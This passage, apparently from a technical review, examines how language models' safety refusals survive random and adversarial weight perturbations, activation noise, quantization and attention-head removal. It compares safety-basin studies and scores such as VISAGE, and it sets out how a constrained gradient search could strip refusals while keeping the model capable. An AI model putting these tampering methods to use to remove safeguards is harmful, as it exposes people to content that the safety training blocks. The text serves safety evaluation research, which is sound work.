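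Adversarial weight perturbations also worked better than random ones in training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random perturbations barely improved test robustness with ρ up to 0.3 and reduced it at 0.6 and above, whereas AWP improved it at sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. Foret and colleagues found that adversarial steps in SAM gave better test accuracy than random steps with the same norm.

These formulas hold only at a minimum and only for small r. Away from a minimum, the change in loss also includes the gradient term ε·∇L(θ). This term averages to zero over random steps because a step and its opposite are equally likely, but the worst step can follow the gradient, and for small r it raises the loss by about r‖∇L(θ)‖. As Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, worst-case sharpness therefore measures different things depending on how close the model is to a minimum. This matters for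 a safety test because a model at a minimum of its training loss need not be at a minimum of the loss that the tester chooses.

Training against the worst case may not flatten the loss in the worst direction. Wen and colleagues proved that, for small radii and learning rates, SAM reduces the largest curvature if it computes each gradient on the whole training set. If it uses one example at a time, it instead reduces the trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, which determines the average case. Real training uses batch sizes between these extremes, and the proof doesn't establish which quantity falls there. Foret and colleagues found that the largest curvature of a network trained on CIFAR-10 was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. But a developer can't assume that SAM protects a model in its worst direction just because it aims to lower the worst-case loss.

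### What flatness predicts about generalisation

A minimum is flat if a wide region around it has roughly the same loss, and sharp if the loss rises quickly nearby. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. The usual intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the loss on the training data, and a small shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

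In an early study, Keskar and colleagues found that training on small batches led to flatter minima and lower test error than training on large ones. Foret and colleagues cite a later comparison of 40 possible predictors of generalisation, in which a measure of sharpness had the highest correlation with it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within radius r of the weights plus a term that depends on the size of the weights. Wen and colleagues note that the proof first uses the average loss over random directions. It then replaces this average with the worst-case loss, which is at least as large, so the limit becomes looser. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the worst-case loss to the average as a predictor of generalisation.

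In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected that the usual measures of sharpness can change even when a network's behavior doesn't. They used the same rescaling that distorts noise tests with a fixed σ. Multiplying one weight matrix by α and dividing the next by α doesn't change the test error, but it multiplies the curvature with respect to the second matrix by α², so α = 10 makes that curvature 100 times as large. By choosing α, they could make the largest curvature of any non-trivial minimum as large as they liked. Another measure, the volume of the region with nearly constant loss, was infinite for every minimum, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

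This rules out raw curvature as a measure, but a better measure might still work. Limiting the perturbation to each layer in proportion to the size of its weights, as AWP does, removes the effect of rescaling whole layers. Adaptive sharpness goes further and scales the limit to the size of each individual weight.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation in modern networks, many of them transformers, the type used in current language models. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper model always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower. Among 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, sharpness didn't predict which ones best classified ordinary ImageNet photographs.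 On drawings and other unusual images, the flatter models consistently did worse.

Their language test is the closest to the case of refusals. It compared 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies were about equally accurate on text like their training data, but on one harder set their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04. This perturbation score therefore couldn't separate models that look alike on the standard test but behave very differently elsewhere, which is what a tester would want it to do.

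They then trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, in conditions close to those of the earlier positive studies. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness predicted test error. When they pooled all the convolutional networks, the correlation dropped to 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. Sharpness mainly correlated with the learning rate, which is sometimes associated with better generalisation and sometimes with worse. A score for refusals could mislead in the same way if a developer's most carefully aligned models also happened to have been trained with a particular learning rate. The score might then separate those models from the others without measuring anything about safety.

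The average and worst case can also rank the same models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 very simple networks for which they knew what determines generalisation. After adjustment for the scale of the weights, the trace predicted test loss well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, but models with a higher trace could have a lower maximum curvature. The trace was the right measure for problems where only a few inputs matter, and the maximum was right where many do.

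### Flat around each point, but only nearby

Flatness in the weights might protect a network against hostile inputs. For a single linear layer, the link is direct because changing the input is equivalent to changing the weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) extended this to deep networks in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, proving that flatness in the last weight matrix limits how much the loss can rise when the input changes slightly. The guarantee holds only in a region around each input where they measured flatness.

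Their formula shows why. For one input, the relative sharpness of that matrix is

‖W‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j) · ‖h‖²

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j and h is the list of activations entering the layer. The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes at 50% each it equals 0.5, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. A confident network is therefore flat whether it is right or wrong.

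Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness and loss in image classifiers while an attack changed the input step by step. Sharpness peaked where the predicted class changed and then fell almost to zero, while the loss stayed high. The altered images had reached what the researchers call the "Uncanny Valley", a broad flat region where the network confidently predicts the wrong class. In another experiment, they multiplied the last weight matrix by up to 50, which makes a network more confident without changing its predictions. The loss then stayed nearly constant for more of the attack before rising sharply, but this initial flat region was still too small to prevent misclassification.

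These experiments used image classifiers. The argument relies on the last layer determining the curvature of the whole network, which isn't true of transformers because their attention layers also add curvature. The warning about confidence probably still applies to language models. A model's loss may look flat under small weight changes only because the model gives its refusals a probability close to 1. That flatness is little evidence of how the model behaves after larger changes, when it might comply just as confidently.

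### Which loss the search should raise

AWP and SAM each raise the loss that the network is training on, but a safety test has no equally obvious loss to raise. A tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the judged labels, so the gradient of the attack success rate is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search directly. The tester has to search with a smooth substitute and then have a judge score the perturbed model's answers.

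One option is to search for the weight perturbation that most increases a general loss, such as the loss on ordinary text. That perturbation will destroy the model's ability to use language, and its ability to refuse along with it. Chen and colleagues searched aligned language models for the worst direction at the same norm as their random noise, and all the abilities they tested collapsed together. This result is therefore weak evidence about tamper resistance, which concerns models that are still capable.

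A loss on the model's own refusals tests safety fine-tuning more directly. This loss is −log p(y | x; θ), averaged over harmful prompts x and the model's usual refusals y. Raising it makes those refusals less likely, but the model could then comply, evade the request or produce nonsense. Nonsense may be the easiest to reach, because damage to the whole model also lowers the probability of a fluent refusal.

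The search therefore also needs a limit on the damage to ordinary abilities, such as a ceiling on how far the loss on harmless text may rise. Without this limit, a large rise in the refusal loss could mean either that the safety training is fragile or that the search has broken the model. The limit makes the search harder, and the tester must choose it and report it alongside the radius.

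## How refusals hold up under random weight changes

In a random test, the tester only has to count refusals and doesn't need to choose a loss. Two studies found that a fair amount of noise barely reduces refusals, while a third found that noise weakens them. The studies used different prompts, judges and noise levels, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues tested four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion weights each: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They moved each model along a random Gaussian direction d, scaled to the norm of each layer:

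f(α) = ASR(θ + αd)

α is the size of the weight change relative to each layer's norm, and a negative α moves the weights in the opposite direction. At each of 20 settings, the researchers ran the first 80 prompts from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and used keyword matching to find refusals. They made the output deterministic so that only the weight change could alter an answer.

In all four models, the ASR stayed near its original level while α was small, then climbed so steeply that Peng and colleagues compare it to a step function. They named the flat region the safety basin. Moving along two random directions at once gave a surface with the same shape. The result surprised them because a few harmful examples are enough to undo safety fine-tuning, so they had thought the aligned model might sit on a sharp point.

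Keyword matching counts nonsense as compliance, so the steep edge could be where the noise stops the model from producing coherent text. To check this, Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-2's answers to 80 ordinary questions. Perplexity rises with the average loss per token, so a low value indicates fluent text. Perplexity stayed low until α rose above 0.4 or fell below −0.4.

Sample answers from one direction support this. At α = −0.25, the model correctly added up a company's spending over two years but also began to write a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but gave a confused answer to the sum. At −0.5 and 0.5, its answers were incoherent. Random noise can remove a refusal from a model that still works, although in this example it took a change of a quarter of each layer's norm.

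The basin also appeared when the researchers used another set of harmful prompts, covering 11 uses that model developers prohibit, and when they replaced keyword matching with a judge model, LlamaGuard 2.

Noise can add refusals as well as remove them. Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, on Llama-2. Four worked on the original model, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted better, probably because the prompts were tuned to the exact original weights. Some perturbed copies of Vicuna without a system prompt also refused more often than the original.

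### VISAGE

Peng and colleagues condensed each curve into a score called VISAGE, which averages the model's safety margin over random weight perturbations:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR(α)), for α between −0.5 and 0.5, where ASR(α) < 100

The researchers stopped at 0.5 because larger weight changes broke the models completely. Each published score is the mean over three random directions. In a check on Llama-2, this mean was close to the mean over eight directions.

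The condition at the end of the formula can change the score considerably. Suppose a tester measures the ASR at eleven settings, from α = −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and gets 100, 100, 60, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 100 and 100. The margins add up to 620. Averaging them over all eleven settings gives a score of 56.4. If the condition excludes the four settings where the ASR is 100, the score is 620/7 = 88.6.

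Suppose a second model has an ASR of 0 at the three central settings and 100 everywhere else. Its basin is narrower, and it scores 27.3 by the first method. But it scores 100 by the second method, which is better than the model with the wider basin.

The published scores fit the second method better. Llama-2's language broke down beyond α = ±0.4, and that region makes up a fifth of the range. If the ASR there was 100, averaging over the whole range would give a VISAGE score of at most 80, but Llama-2 scored 85.32. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work. A high VISAGE score is therefore weak evidence that a model tolerates large weight changes.

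| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Role-play prompt | Llama-2's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 81.10 | 78.40 | 90.40 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 86.56 | 85.32 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 75.54 | 73.69 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 52.65 | 85.66 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.61 | 81.62 |
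| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 56.13 | 77.13 | 80.18 |

Llama-3 is first in the main ranking with a score of 90.40, followed by Llama-2 with 85.32, Mistral v0.2 with 82.04 and Vicuna v1.5 with 77.37. Without noise, these four models are hard to tell apart, since their ASRs on all 520 AdvBench prompts lie between 0.19% and 2.5%. Elsewhere the paper gives Vicuna v1.5 a score of 73.26 without explaining the difference, but Vicuna ranks last with either score.

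The ranking depends on the system prompt, however. Llama-3 has no default system prompt, so its score of 90.40 was measured with Llama-2's, which instructs the model to avoid harmful content. Vicuna v1.5 scores eight points higher than Mistral v0.2 when all four models use that prompt, and it also scores higher when neither has a system prompt. With the role-play prompt, which instructs the model to obey the user absolutely, Llama-3 drops to third. Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama-2's prompt improves safety "universally", but in their own table Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 score lower with it than with their default prompts.

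VISAGE thus scores a model together with its system prompt. Anyone who has the weights can delete the prompt, so scores measured without it are more relevant to tampering. Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE as a predictor of damage from fine-tuning, a separate claim that needs evidence from fine-tuned models.

### Basins for other abilities and larger models

Peng and colleagues thought the basin was specific to safety, because Llama-2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed gradually and irregularly under noise. Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities too. They added unscaled Gaussian noise to chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, and tested general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusals of AdvBench prompts. They attribute Peng and colleagues' result to the scoring method, which they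 say was based on likelihood.

Qwen2.5-7B handled every harmful test prompt safely at noise levels up to σ = 0.001. Its mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to σ = 0.0015. Its programming score started at 0.88, was still 0.80 at σ = 0.003, fell to 0.45 at σ = 0.005 and reached zero at σ = 0.006.

The relative width of the basins matters for tampering. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge, so noise strong enough to remove refusals would also damage the rest of the model. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower, which leaves a range of levels at which noise removes refusals but preserves basic abilities. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, in three models that take images as well as text, the ability to read text in images had the widest basin, while safety and complex visual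 reasoning had narrower ones.

Larger models had wider basins. Among Qwen2.5 models, the curve for the 0.5-billion-weight model was smooth, with hardly any flat region. The 7-billion model had a clear basin, and the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide. This comparison used the same σ scale for every model, so differences in typical weight size could partly explain the trend. But Peng and colleagues scaled noise to each layer and also found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than in the 7-billion one, so the trend is probably not just a result of how the researchers measured noise.

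The mismatch between σ = 0.003 and σ = 0.03 is not the only one in Chen and colleagues' safety claims for Qwen2.5-7B:

| σ | Claim about Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | the safety score stays at exactly 100% up to this level |
| 0.003 | at least 90% of answers are safe on average (main text) |
| 0.01 | over 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged |
| 0.01 | refusals change their wording but not their meaning |
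| 0.02 | over 65% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged |
| 0.03 | at least 90% of answers are safe on average (appendix) |

A model whose programming score is zero at a noise level of 0.006 is unlikely to write fluent, well-reasoned refusals at 0.01. Noise of 0.01 could amount to a change of about 50%, the size at which Peng and colleagues found models completely broken. According to the appendix, the test of unchanged scores covered noise levels from 0 to 0.003, not 0.01. Based on the levels reported with raw scores, which are the safest guide, the strictly flat region for safety is about 0.001.

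### Why refusal rates change suddenly

When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead of task success, the basin disappeared and the curve became smooth. An example shows how both curves can describe the same model. Suppose a model begins its answer with either a refusal or compliance, whichever is more probable. As the noise grows, the probability of refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss on the refusal rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.11, 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80. But the model refuses at the first four noise levels and complies at the fifth, so the ASR for this prompt stays at 0 and then jumps to 100.

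The attack success rate (ASR) can therefore stay flat as noise increases, even while the model gets closer to failing. Two models could both refuse every prompt at some noise level, one with a refusal probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.55, and only the second would be close to failing. A tester who also recorded the loss on the refusals would see the difference.

Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold does not fully describe the basin. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy to hack into a government database, then repeated the request with nine noisy copies of the model. Each copy always chose the most probable token, so any change in the answer came from the weight noise. All nine refused, but the wording varied. One declined in a single short sentence before giving its reasons, and another offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

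The noise was therefore large enough to change which tokens the model chose, and the refusals didn't depend on one memorised sentence. The choice between refusing and complying could still have a separate threshold, with many possible wordings on the refusing side. The demonstration also used only one prompt, which was blatantly harmful.

### A study in which noise weakened refusals

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Aligned but Fragile*. (They are not the team that injected noise to detect wrong answers.) They applied weight noise, activation noise and quantization to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran harmful prompts from HarmBench, another standard collection.

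Three judges scored the answers. The HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer carries out the harmful request, Llama Guard 3 labels answers as safe or unsafe, and a prefix check looks for standard refusal openings. The paper labels the prefix-check score "AdvBench ASR" because the method comes from AdvBench, but the prompts come from HarmBench. General accuracy in the table is an average over 11 ordinary tests.

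| Change to Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | General accuracy (%) | ASR, HarmBench classifier (%) | ASR, Llama Guard 3 (%) | ASR, prefix check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
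| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9 | 25.7 | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

Every change raised the ASR according to every judge, but the effect of weight noise was modest. The percentages are consistent with a set of 300 prompts, so the strongest weight noise raised the number of harmful answers from about 32 to 50 by the HarmBench classifier's count. The standard error of each rate is about two percentage points, which makes the smallest increase, from 10.7% to 14.7%, fairly uncertain by itself.

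Four-bit quantization and the weakest weight noise lowered general accuracy by similar amounts, 2.5 and 2.9 points, but quantization raised the classifier's ASR by 10.3 points and noise raised it by only 4.0. For this model, using noise to stand in for rounding, at a matched loss of general accuracy, would have underestimated the accidental damage that rounding does to refusals. Kadadekar's finding that quantization error is larger in safety-related neurons would help explain this.

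Qwen2-7B-Instruct behaved differently. Its ASR under the HarmBench classifier was 29.7% before any change, 27.7% with 4-bit weights, and 31.4%, 30.2% and 24.9% at increasing levels of weight noise. By this measure, neither noise nor 4-bit weights clearly weakened its refusals. But its ASR measured by the prefix check rose from 33.3% to 39.9% under the strongest weight noise.

### Noise level, prompts or scoring

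Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement with the basin studies. When Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2 to four bits, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, so the model could no longer write coherently. Its ASR was 100% under the prefix check, 72% under Llama Guard 3, and 0% under the HarmBench classifier.

The same thing probably happened on a smaller scale at the highest level of activation noise in Llama-3, where ASR rose sharply according to two judges but fell slightly according to the classifier. Llama Guard's high score for broken text also weakens Peng and colleagues' check with LlamaGuard 2, since that earlier version may have scored broken text too highly as well. But at lower noise levels, all three judges rated more of Llama-3's answers as harmful, so scoring errors don't explain the whole effect.

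The noise levels are harder to compare because Liu and colleagues describe their weight noise as absolute, with σ between 1 and 2, but give no unit. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would be far larger than the weights, which are typically a few hundredths in size. The unit may be a thousandth, though that is only a guess. In that case, σ = 1 means 0.001, the level at which Chen and colleagues' strictly flat region ends in Qwen2.5-7B, and there is little conflict between the studies. But the noise was not negligible. Even the weakest weight noise lowered Llama-3's general accuracy by nearly three points, whereas the basin results describe noise that leaves benchmark scores unchanged.

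The prompts are probably the most important difference. The unaltered Llama-3 had an ASR of 0.38% on AdvBench in Peng and colleagues' test, with Llama-2's system prompt added, and 13.3% on HarmBench by the similar prefix check. AdvBench mostly consists of blatant requests, which the model presumably refuses with a probability close to 1, so it takes a lot of noise to make the model comply. The model already fails on about one in eight HarmBench prompts, and it likely only just refuses some of the others, so a little noise can be enough to make it comply with those. If so, the edge of the basin depends on the prompts as well as the model, and lies closer in for harder prompts. This would be easy to test by running both sets of prompts on the same noisy copies with the same judge.

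A rise in ASR from 11% to 17% looks nearly flat on a plot that runs from 0 to 100 and ends in a sharp increase, but it looks substantial in a table. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, this rise inside the basin may matter as much as the point where ASR increases sharply.

### Noise in the activations

Of the methods researchers have tried on refusals, additive activation noise is the most similar to dropout, because both act on activations. Liu and colleagues scaled the noise to a fraction of the activations' standard deviation. At 5%, the noise raised Llama-3's attack success rate (ASR), as measured by the classifier, from 10.7% to 14.2%. At 10%, the ASR reached 25.7%, but general accuracy fell by 11 points.

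Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, report much larger effects. They tested 12 models on the first 100 AdvBench prompts, adding Gaussian noise to the activations of each layer in turn while the model wrote its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, noise in the most sensitive layer produced harmful answers to 41% of the prompts, and noise in at least one layer did so for 96%. The figures for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were 45% and 89%.

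Gu and colleagues added noise as large as the activations themselves, although they call these perturbations minor. They rescaled the noise to match the activations' mean and standard deviation, which also gives it the same norm. By comparison, Liu and colleagues' strongest activation noise was 12% of the standard deviation.

The any-layer figure also gives each prompt many chances to fail. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so if noise in each layer independently had a 10% chance of breaking a refusal, 97% of prompts would fail in at least one layer. Real layers aren't independent, and Gu and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to fail in several layers, so this calculation only shows how quickly repeated attempts add up. The any-layer figure is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve by trying every layer, but not of how often a random disturbance breaks a refusal.

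The result for the most sensitive layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% or 65%, depending on which of three random seeds was used. The judge agreed with human labels on only 79 of the 100 answers checked, which adds to the uncertainty. The study's percentages are therefore rough, but it still shows that large random weight changes can turn refusals into compliance.

### Dropout and attention heads

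None of these noise studies applied dropout to refusals. Two other studies came closer by switching off attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Switching off a head sets its whole output to zero, which is a structured form of dropout.

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind as a control. In each of the Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma models, it switched off 20 attention heads chosen at random from those not already identified as important for safety, then ran 50 harmful prompts. The intact models had refused 39, 49 and 50 of these prompts, and all 138 refusals persisted. However, 20 heads are only 2% of a model with 1,024. The result shows that refusals can survive a small, random loss of less important heads. It does not show how many heads they could survive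 losing, or how ordinary dropout across all units would affect them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, instead dropped whole attention heads at random during safety training, so that models couldn't rely on a few of them to refuse. They had estimated how much each head contributed to refusals and found that a small group contributed most. Switching off 50 selected heads made Llama-3 comply with requests it had refused. In the models trained with dropout, refusals depended on more heads and survived more targeted removals.

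The co-adaptation account of dropout would predict this result. But the test removed selected heads, so it measured resistance to targeted damage rather than to random changes. The outcome is also difficult to judge, because removing around 200 heads made the models' answers very short or incoherent. In an earlier Qwen chat model, the share of evasive answers, along the lines of not understanding the question, rose from 4% with 100 heads removed to 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. As Huang and colleagues point out, such answers don't mean that the model has recovered its safety training.

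A direct test would switch off a random share of all units, keep the same mask for every prompt, and report refusals alongside general accuracy. It would also have to repeat this with many masks, since any one mask might happen to spare the important units. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Shahani and colleagues in which noise in the intermediate activations weakened models' guardrails, but that doesn't answer the question about dropout either.

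### How many random directions are enough

Before sampling any directions, the tester has to define a pass, such as an ASR increase of no more than five points at α = 0.1. If a share q of all directions passes, the probability that n random directions all pass is qⁿ. If q were 95% or lower, the probability of 59 passes in a row would be at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. So after 59 passes out of 59, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all directions pass. If one direction fails, the tester needs a total of 93 directions to support the same statement.

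By the same reasoning, three passes out of three show only that at least 37% of directions pass, and eight out of eight show at least 69%. Peng and colleagues used three directions to estimate an average score, which is easier if the directions give similar results. Chen and colleagues report that different directions gave nearly identical curves. But a stable average over a few directions doesn't establish how common failing directions are. A tester could instead run 80 prompts on 59 directions at a single noise level, which takes 4,720 answers, about as many as Peng and colleagues' 4,800.

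Chen and colleagues calculated such a bound using the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. Their interval splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit, so at 95% confidence it needs 72 straight passes instead of 59 to reach the same lower limit. They used 99% confidence and 100,000 samples, and concluded that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged. The doubt about the noise level applies to this claim too.

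Their other claim, that at least 90% of answers are safe on average under noise, still allows some noisy copies to be completely unsafe. The average would be 90% if every noisy copy answered 90% of prompts safely, but also if nine copies out of ten answered every prompt safely and the tenth complied with everything.

Testing the same prompts in more random directions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only a small set of prompts. If a model refuses all 80 prompts, and they are a fair sample of the requests that matter, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence.

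A model can pass every random test and still have rare directions of weight change that break its refusals. After 59 passes without a failure, up to one direction in twenty could still break refusals, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes 2,995 passes, and one in a million takes about three million. The directions that matter most for deliberate tampering may be far rarer than that. In a model with 7 billion weights, the probability that a random step has at least half its length along one particular direction is less than 1 in 10^400,000,000. Random sampling could not feasibly find such a direction, but an attacker can search for it with gradients.

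## How refusals hold up in the worst directions

Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the worst direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 8-billion-weight Mistral model, the three models they had tested with random noise. All three failed at the smallest step tested. They lost every other ability too, so the failure was not specific to safety.

### A search that breaks every model

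The search looks for the direction δ that solves

max_δ L(θ + αδ), with ‖δ‖² = d

where d is the number of weights and α sets the length of the step. The worst-case step is therefore as long as a random step with σ = α. Chen and colleagues improved δ by gradient steps and rescaled it after each one. This makes the search stronger than the single uphill step that is usual in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

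L is the share of benchmark questions that the model gets wrong. Like the attack success rate, it has no useful gradient, so the search must have followed a smooth substitute. Chen and colleagues don't name the substitute. If it was the loss on ordinary text, the collapse of everything is unsurprising.

Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusals at increasing values of α. In every model, all four curves peaked at the smallest α, so they lie on top of one another in the plots. The researchers compare the shape to a cliff.

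Because Chen and colleagues rescaled each curve so that its best value is 0 and its worst is 1, the plots show less about the refusals than they seem to. A refusal curve at 1 means that the model was as unsafe as it became anywhere along the line, but it could still have been refusing many requests.

The smallest step was probably also long. The published noise results for Qwen2.5-7B go up in steps of 0.0005. If the worst-case plots used the same spacing, the first step had a norm of 0.0005 × 83,666 ≈ 42, nearly 600 times as far as a harmful fine-tuning run moved the weights in the same study. The experiment shows that a change of this length can destroy a model, but it doesn't show how short a destructive change could be.

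A test can't rank models that all fail it, so a tester could shorten the step until some models pass, then score each model by the shortest step that breaks it. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this. It derives a limit on how much safety a model can lose if fine-tuning keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the aligned ones. The limit depends on that distance and on the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can change within that distance.

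A search gives only a lower bound on this constant. If it finds that the loss rises by 1 at a distance of 4, the constant is at least 0.25, but a better search might find a larger rise. A search can therefore prove that a model is fragile but not that it is robust.

Even with a shorter step, destroying all of a model's abilities is different from removing the safeguards of a working model. Chen and colleagues nevertheless use the cliff to explain why fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can undo safety training. Their own results don't fit that explanation well. When they moved Qwen2.5-7B along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning run, its refusals collapsed but its other abilities survived, so that direction can't be equivalent to the one that destroyed everything.

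### A search that keeps the model capable

The remedy is to search for harmful compliance under a limit on lost ability. As a constrained problem, this is

max_v C(θ + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ ρ‖W_l‖ in every layer l, and U(θ + v) ≥ (1 − κ) U(θ)

C measures harmful compliance, for example with the StrongREJECT score, and U is the score on a test of general ability. κ is the share of U the tester allows the model to lose. With κ = 0.1, a model that scores 45% on the ability test before the weight change must score at least 40.5% after it.

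Hossain and colleagues' rule for counting attacks amounts to κ = 0.1 on the MMLU-Pro test, with no limit on distance. When they dropped the ability limit and selected the most harmful fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Even with the ability limit, at least one attack on each of the 21 models they tested produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defences, the highest scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90. The ability limit makes the failures meaningful, but the models' scores still differ little under full-strength attacks. Ranking the models would also require a limit on distance or on the attacker's effort.

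The ability limit is also hard to enforce precisely. The permitted drop is only 4.5 points, but Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for a model scoring near 45%. Using the same questions before and after tampering makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but picking the most harmful of 40 trials may still favour a model that passed the ability test by luck.

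One ability test can't replace all the others either. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores on each of four other ability tests did too in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports rejecting models that fail MMLU-Pro, but it doesn't show that a model that passes can still program or follow instructions.

The data that the search needs depends on which smooth loss it uses in place of C. A loss computed on the model's own refusals requires no harmful answers. *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (2025) solves the opposite problem, finding a small weight change that makes answers to jailbreak prompts safer. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of a set of safe tokens, so it doesn't require complete answers.

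Even with the ability limit, a search for weight changes that reduce refusals can end in nonsense, because a model could stay fluent on harmless text and still answer harmful prompts incoherently. Searching directly for compliance avoids this, but the tester then has to obtain examples of harmful answers and keep them secure.

Each step of this search needs one gradient on harmful prompts and another on harmless text. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 7-billion-weight model take up 14 gigabytes. The weight change and its gradient each take up another 14, for a total of 42 gigabytes before counting activations. The tester must then have a judge score the altered model's answers, and repeat the search with other settings in case the first attempt was weak.

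By this point the test is very close to simulated harmful fine-tuning. If L_c is the loss on examples of compliance, the simplest search takes one step of length r:

v = −r ∇L_c(θ) / ‖∇L_c(θ)‖

The adversarial perturbation is a fixed-length step of gradient descent on harmful examples. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses the same step during safety training and describes it as simulating the update an attacker would make.

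Adversarial weight perturbation differs from a fine-tuning attack mainly in that it explicitly limits how far the weights can move. This lets a tester compare models at the same perturbation radius, whereas fine-tuning for a fixed number of steps can move different models by different amounts. However, the adversarial version loses much of the simplicity and low compute requirements that made perturbation tests attractive.

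### The directions that fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning directions fall somewhere between random and worst-case directions. Chen and colleagues subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of three fine-tuned versions. They scaled each difference up to the norm of their random noise and tested the model at several points along each direction.

One version came from the model's developers, and Chen and colleagues treat its training data as similar to the original data. Along that version's direction, the basins looked much like those under random noise. The second version was trained for one epoch on the general instructions in Alpaca. Along its direction, the basins were narrower and had sharper edges.

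The third version had been trained for ten steps on harmful examples from AdvBench, which taught it to open its answers with a phrase of agreement. Its refusals collapsed quickly, while its knowledge, mathematics and programming held up about as well as they did under random noise. A safety test needs to find this combination, and the unrestricted search missed it.

These curves follow fixed directions well past the point where the harmful training run stopped. Further training would probably have changed direction, so the curves don't show how a finished model would behave. The safety test also drew on AdvBench, which supplied the harmful training examples, so refusals of other requests may have lasted longer.

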